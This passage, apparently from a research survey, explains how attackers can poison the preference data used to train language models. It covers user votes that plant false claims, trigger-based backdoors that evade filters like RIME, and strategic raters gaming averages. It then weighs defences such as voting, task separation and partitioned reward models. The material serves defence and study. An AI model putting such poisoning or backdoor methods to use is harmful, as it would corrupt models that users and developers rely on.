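Hillel and colleagues report that an attacker with only user access needed just hundreds of such interactions to make the model repeat false claims in new contexts. The same kind of attack made the model produce insecure code and false financial news, again without noticeable damage to general ability, and it worked with both DPO and KTO. They also checked that a user could get GPT-5 to write unwanted replies, but did not retrain GPT-5 on the votes.

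It is harder to tell how many votes an attacker would need on a real service. In these experiments, 200 hostile examples made up a tenth of the data, but they would be only 0.02% of a million votes. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share, in which case a larger dataset would offer little protection. Rando and Tramèr's result with two passes of PPO suggested that the share matters more. The difference may depend on how much honest data covers the same subject. For example, thousands of honest votes about recipes may do little to correct a false claim about an obscure company.

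In a real service, an attacker could also create many accounts, and a developer could filter the votes or give them little weight. The experiments did not reproduce either of these conditions.

### Raters who exaggerate to get their way

Some raters misreport their views because they want the model to behave as they think best. This strategic misreporting differs from sabotage because the rater may want a good assistant. Suppose three people rate how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 100. Their honest answers are 40, 50 and 70, which average 53. If the third person answers 100 instead, the average rises to 63, which is closer to the 70 they want.

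Raters who only compare replies can do something similar. In the earlier Borda count example, 60% of people rank three replies in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Honest comparisons put B first, with an average win rate of 70%, compared with 60% for A.

If the people who like A best falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 40%, C's rises to 50% and A's stays at 60%, so A comes first. A still comes first if only slightly more than a third of A's supporters lie. None of them has to rank a bad reply above their favourite, so their labels may not look suspicious.

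A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting. Taking the median of the three caution ratings is strategyproof if each rater wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. The median is 50, and the third rater cannot raise it by answering 100 instead of 70.

When all raters are honest, the median is somewhat less accurate than the average. If there are many raters and their errors follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 57% more raters to be as precise as the average.

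Strategyproof methods also cannot use what raters report about the strength of their preferences. Suppose a method chooses between two replies. If reporting a larger loss from one of them could change the result in a rater's favour, a rater with a small loss would have a reason to exaggerate. The method can therefore count only which reply each rater prefers.

A majority vote would choose reply A in the earlier example, where 70% of users gain 1 and 30% lose 10, even though users would lose 2.3 on average. A developer could require a larger majority before choosing A, but would have to set that threshold in advance, without relying on what people say they would lose.

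The limits are stricter with three or more possible results. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, if a rule does not use chance, places no restrictions on people's preferences, and allows at least three results to win, then either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting or one person decides every result. Strategyproof methods avoid this by restricting the preferences they allow, as the median does, or by using chance.

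A strategyproof method does not prevent sabotage by itself. It gives people no reason to lie about what they want, but a saboteur may truthfully want a harmful result. Taking the median rating still limits the damage from a few saboteurs. With three raters, for example, one saboteur cannot move the median outside the range of the other two ratings.

### What the defences guarantee

#### Removing suspicious labels

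Wu and colleagues tested four defences. One removed the labels that fitted the reward model worst, two looked for unusual data in other ways, and the fourth, ALIBI, added random noise to the labels so that no single label had much influence. They could run only three of the defences in the language setting, and none had a significant effect, even though only 0.3% of the labels were hostile.

ALIBI did better in other experiments, though no defence was consistently effective. For recommendations with 10% of labels reversed, it reduced the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped on the hopping and walking tasks, but not on the reaching task.

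Filters such as RIME rely on wrong labels being scattered exceptions, but hostile annotators can mislabel in a consistent pattern. If they favour the harmful reply in every comparison with a certain trigger, the reward model may quickly learn to predict those labels, and the filter would then fail to flag them.

Altered replies can be hard to spot too. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a language model to produce replies very similar to the originals, and they consider such data difficult to detect automatically. The attack might be easier to detect in the finished model. People would soon notice a model that mentions the same company in 95% of its replies, even when it is irrelevant. A backdoor is harder to notice because testers are unlikely to use the trigger by chance.

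#### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If a developer knows that annotators flip a share ε of labels at random, the developer can estimate what the honest labels would have been:

honest share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 20%, the formula converts reply A's noisy 64% share in the kettle example back to the original 73%. The correction is guaranteed to hold on average when flips are random and their rate is known, and random variation shrinks as the developer collects more labels.

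Hostile annotators choose which labels to flip, but the correction formula assumes that flips are random. Suppose 5% of all labels are hostile, all on prompts that contain a trigger, and the harmful reply wins 100% of comparisons on those prompts. With ε at 5%, the formula estimates that the harmful reply would win 106% of comparisons under honest labelling, which is impossible. Training with this correction pushes the policy even further towards the harmful reply.

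A method called rDPO builds this kind of correction into DPO. Fu and colleagues tested it and three other alternatives to DPO on attacks that lowered helpfulness or harmlessness. The average damage was 30 points with DPO and 29 with rDPO. IPO, which limits how far training can widen the gap between two replies, helped most, with average damage of 23 points. But its models' helpfulness also changed more when the trigger was absent, by 21 points compared with 12 for DPO.

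#### More annotators and separate tasks

The number of annotators can matter more than the number of labels. Wu and colleagues note that about 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in an open safety dataset. If each did an equal share, four hostile annotators would control nearly 6% of it. Rando and Tramèr suggest that an attacker might find it impractical to alter 5% of the data, but a few people might be able to do so in such a small workforce.

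Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators, giving each a small share of the work, and taking a majority vote on each pair. Voting protects some pairs better than others. Suppose four of 70 annotators always choose the worse reply. On an easy pair, where honest annotators are right 98% of the time, a single label has a 7.6% chance of being wrong, compared with 1.6% for a majority vote of three.

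On a close pair, where honest annotators are right 73% of the time, the hostile annotators raise the error rate of a single label from 27% to 31%, and that of a majority vote of three from 18% to 23%. Voting still gives better labels overall, but it does not reduce the hostile annotators' effect on close pairs, because one hostile vote can decide the result when the other two annotators disagree.

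As another inexpensive change, Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another compare the replies. If 5% of annotators are hostile and the developer assigns the work at random, a hostile prompt will reach another hostile annotator only about 5% of the time. Honest annotators would label the rest, and their labels would teach the reward model to ignore the trigger. This does not work directly for users' votes, since the same person usually writes the prompt and rates the reply, but a company could ask independent annotators to check a sample of those votes.

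Baumgärtner and colleagues propose using different sources for SFT and reward model data, or getting the reward model data from a trusted source. Their test with a clean reward model supports this, although they used it only to rank replies and did not train a new policy on the top-ranked ones. The protection disappears if the attacker can tamper with both sources.

#### Guarantees against a limited number of attackers

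A developer can get a stronger guarantee by dividing the annotators into groups and training a separate reward model on each group's labels. Suppose 11 reward models vote on which of two replies is better, and the result is 9 to 2. Each hostile annotator belongs to one group and can corrupt at most one model. Three hostile annotators can therefore change the result to no worse than 6 to 5, whatever labels, prompts or replies they choose, but four could reverse it.

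The guarantee requires each annotator account to belong to a different person, since one person with many accounts could enter several groups. Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only about an eleventh of it. If the groups would split 6 to 5 when all annotators are honest, a single hostile annotator can change the result. The guarantee covers only one comparison at a time, so a policy could still find another reply that most of the reward models overrate.

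### Whether anyone has done this outside the laboratory

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker changing a production AI system by altering its preference data. Researchers simulated all the attacks in these studies, and Wu and colleagues call practical exploitation "an open research question". The 2025 GPT-4o update shows that ordinary users' votes can feed into the training of a widely used model, but OpenAI's account does not involve an attacker.

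The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that production systems are safe. A successful backdoor might go unnoticed unless someone used its trigger, and outsiders usually cannot inspect a company's preference data or find out who labelled it. Few people may have tried such an attack. Someone who wants a harmful answer can often look instead for a prompt that gets past a model's safety training, which requires no access to the training data and gives immediate results if it works.
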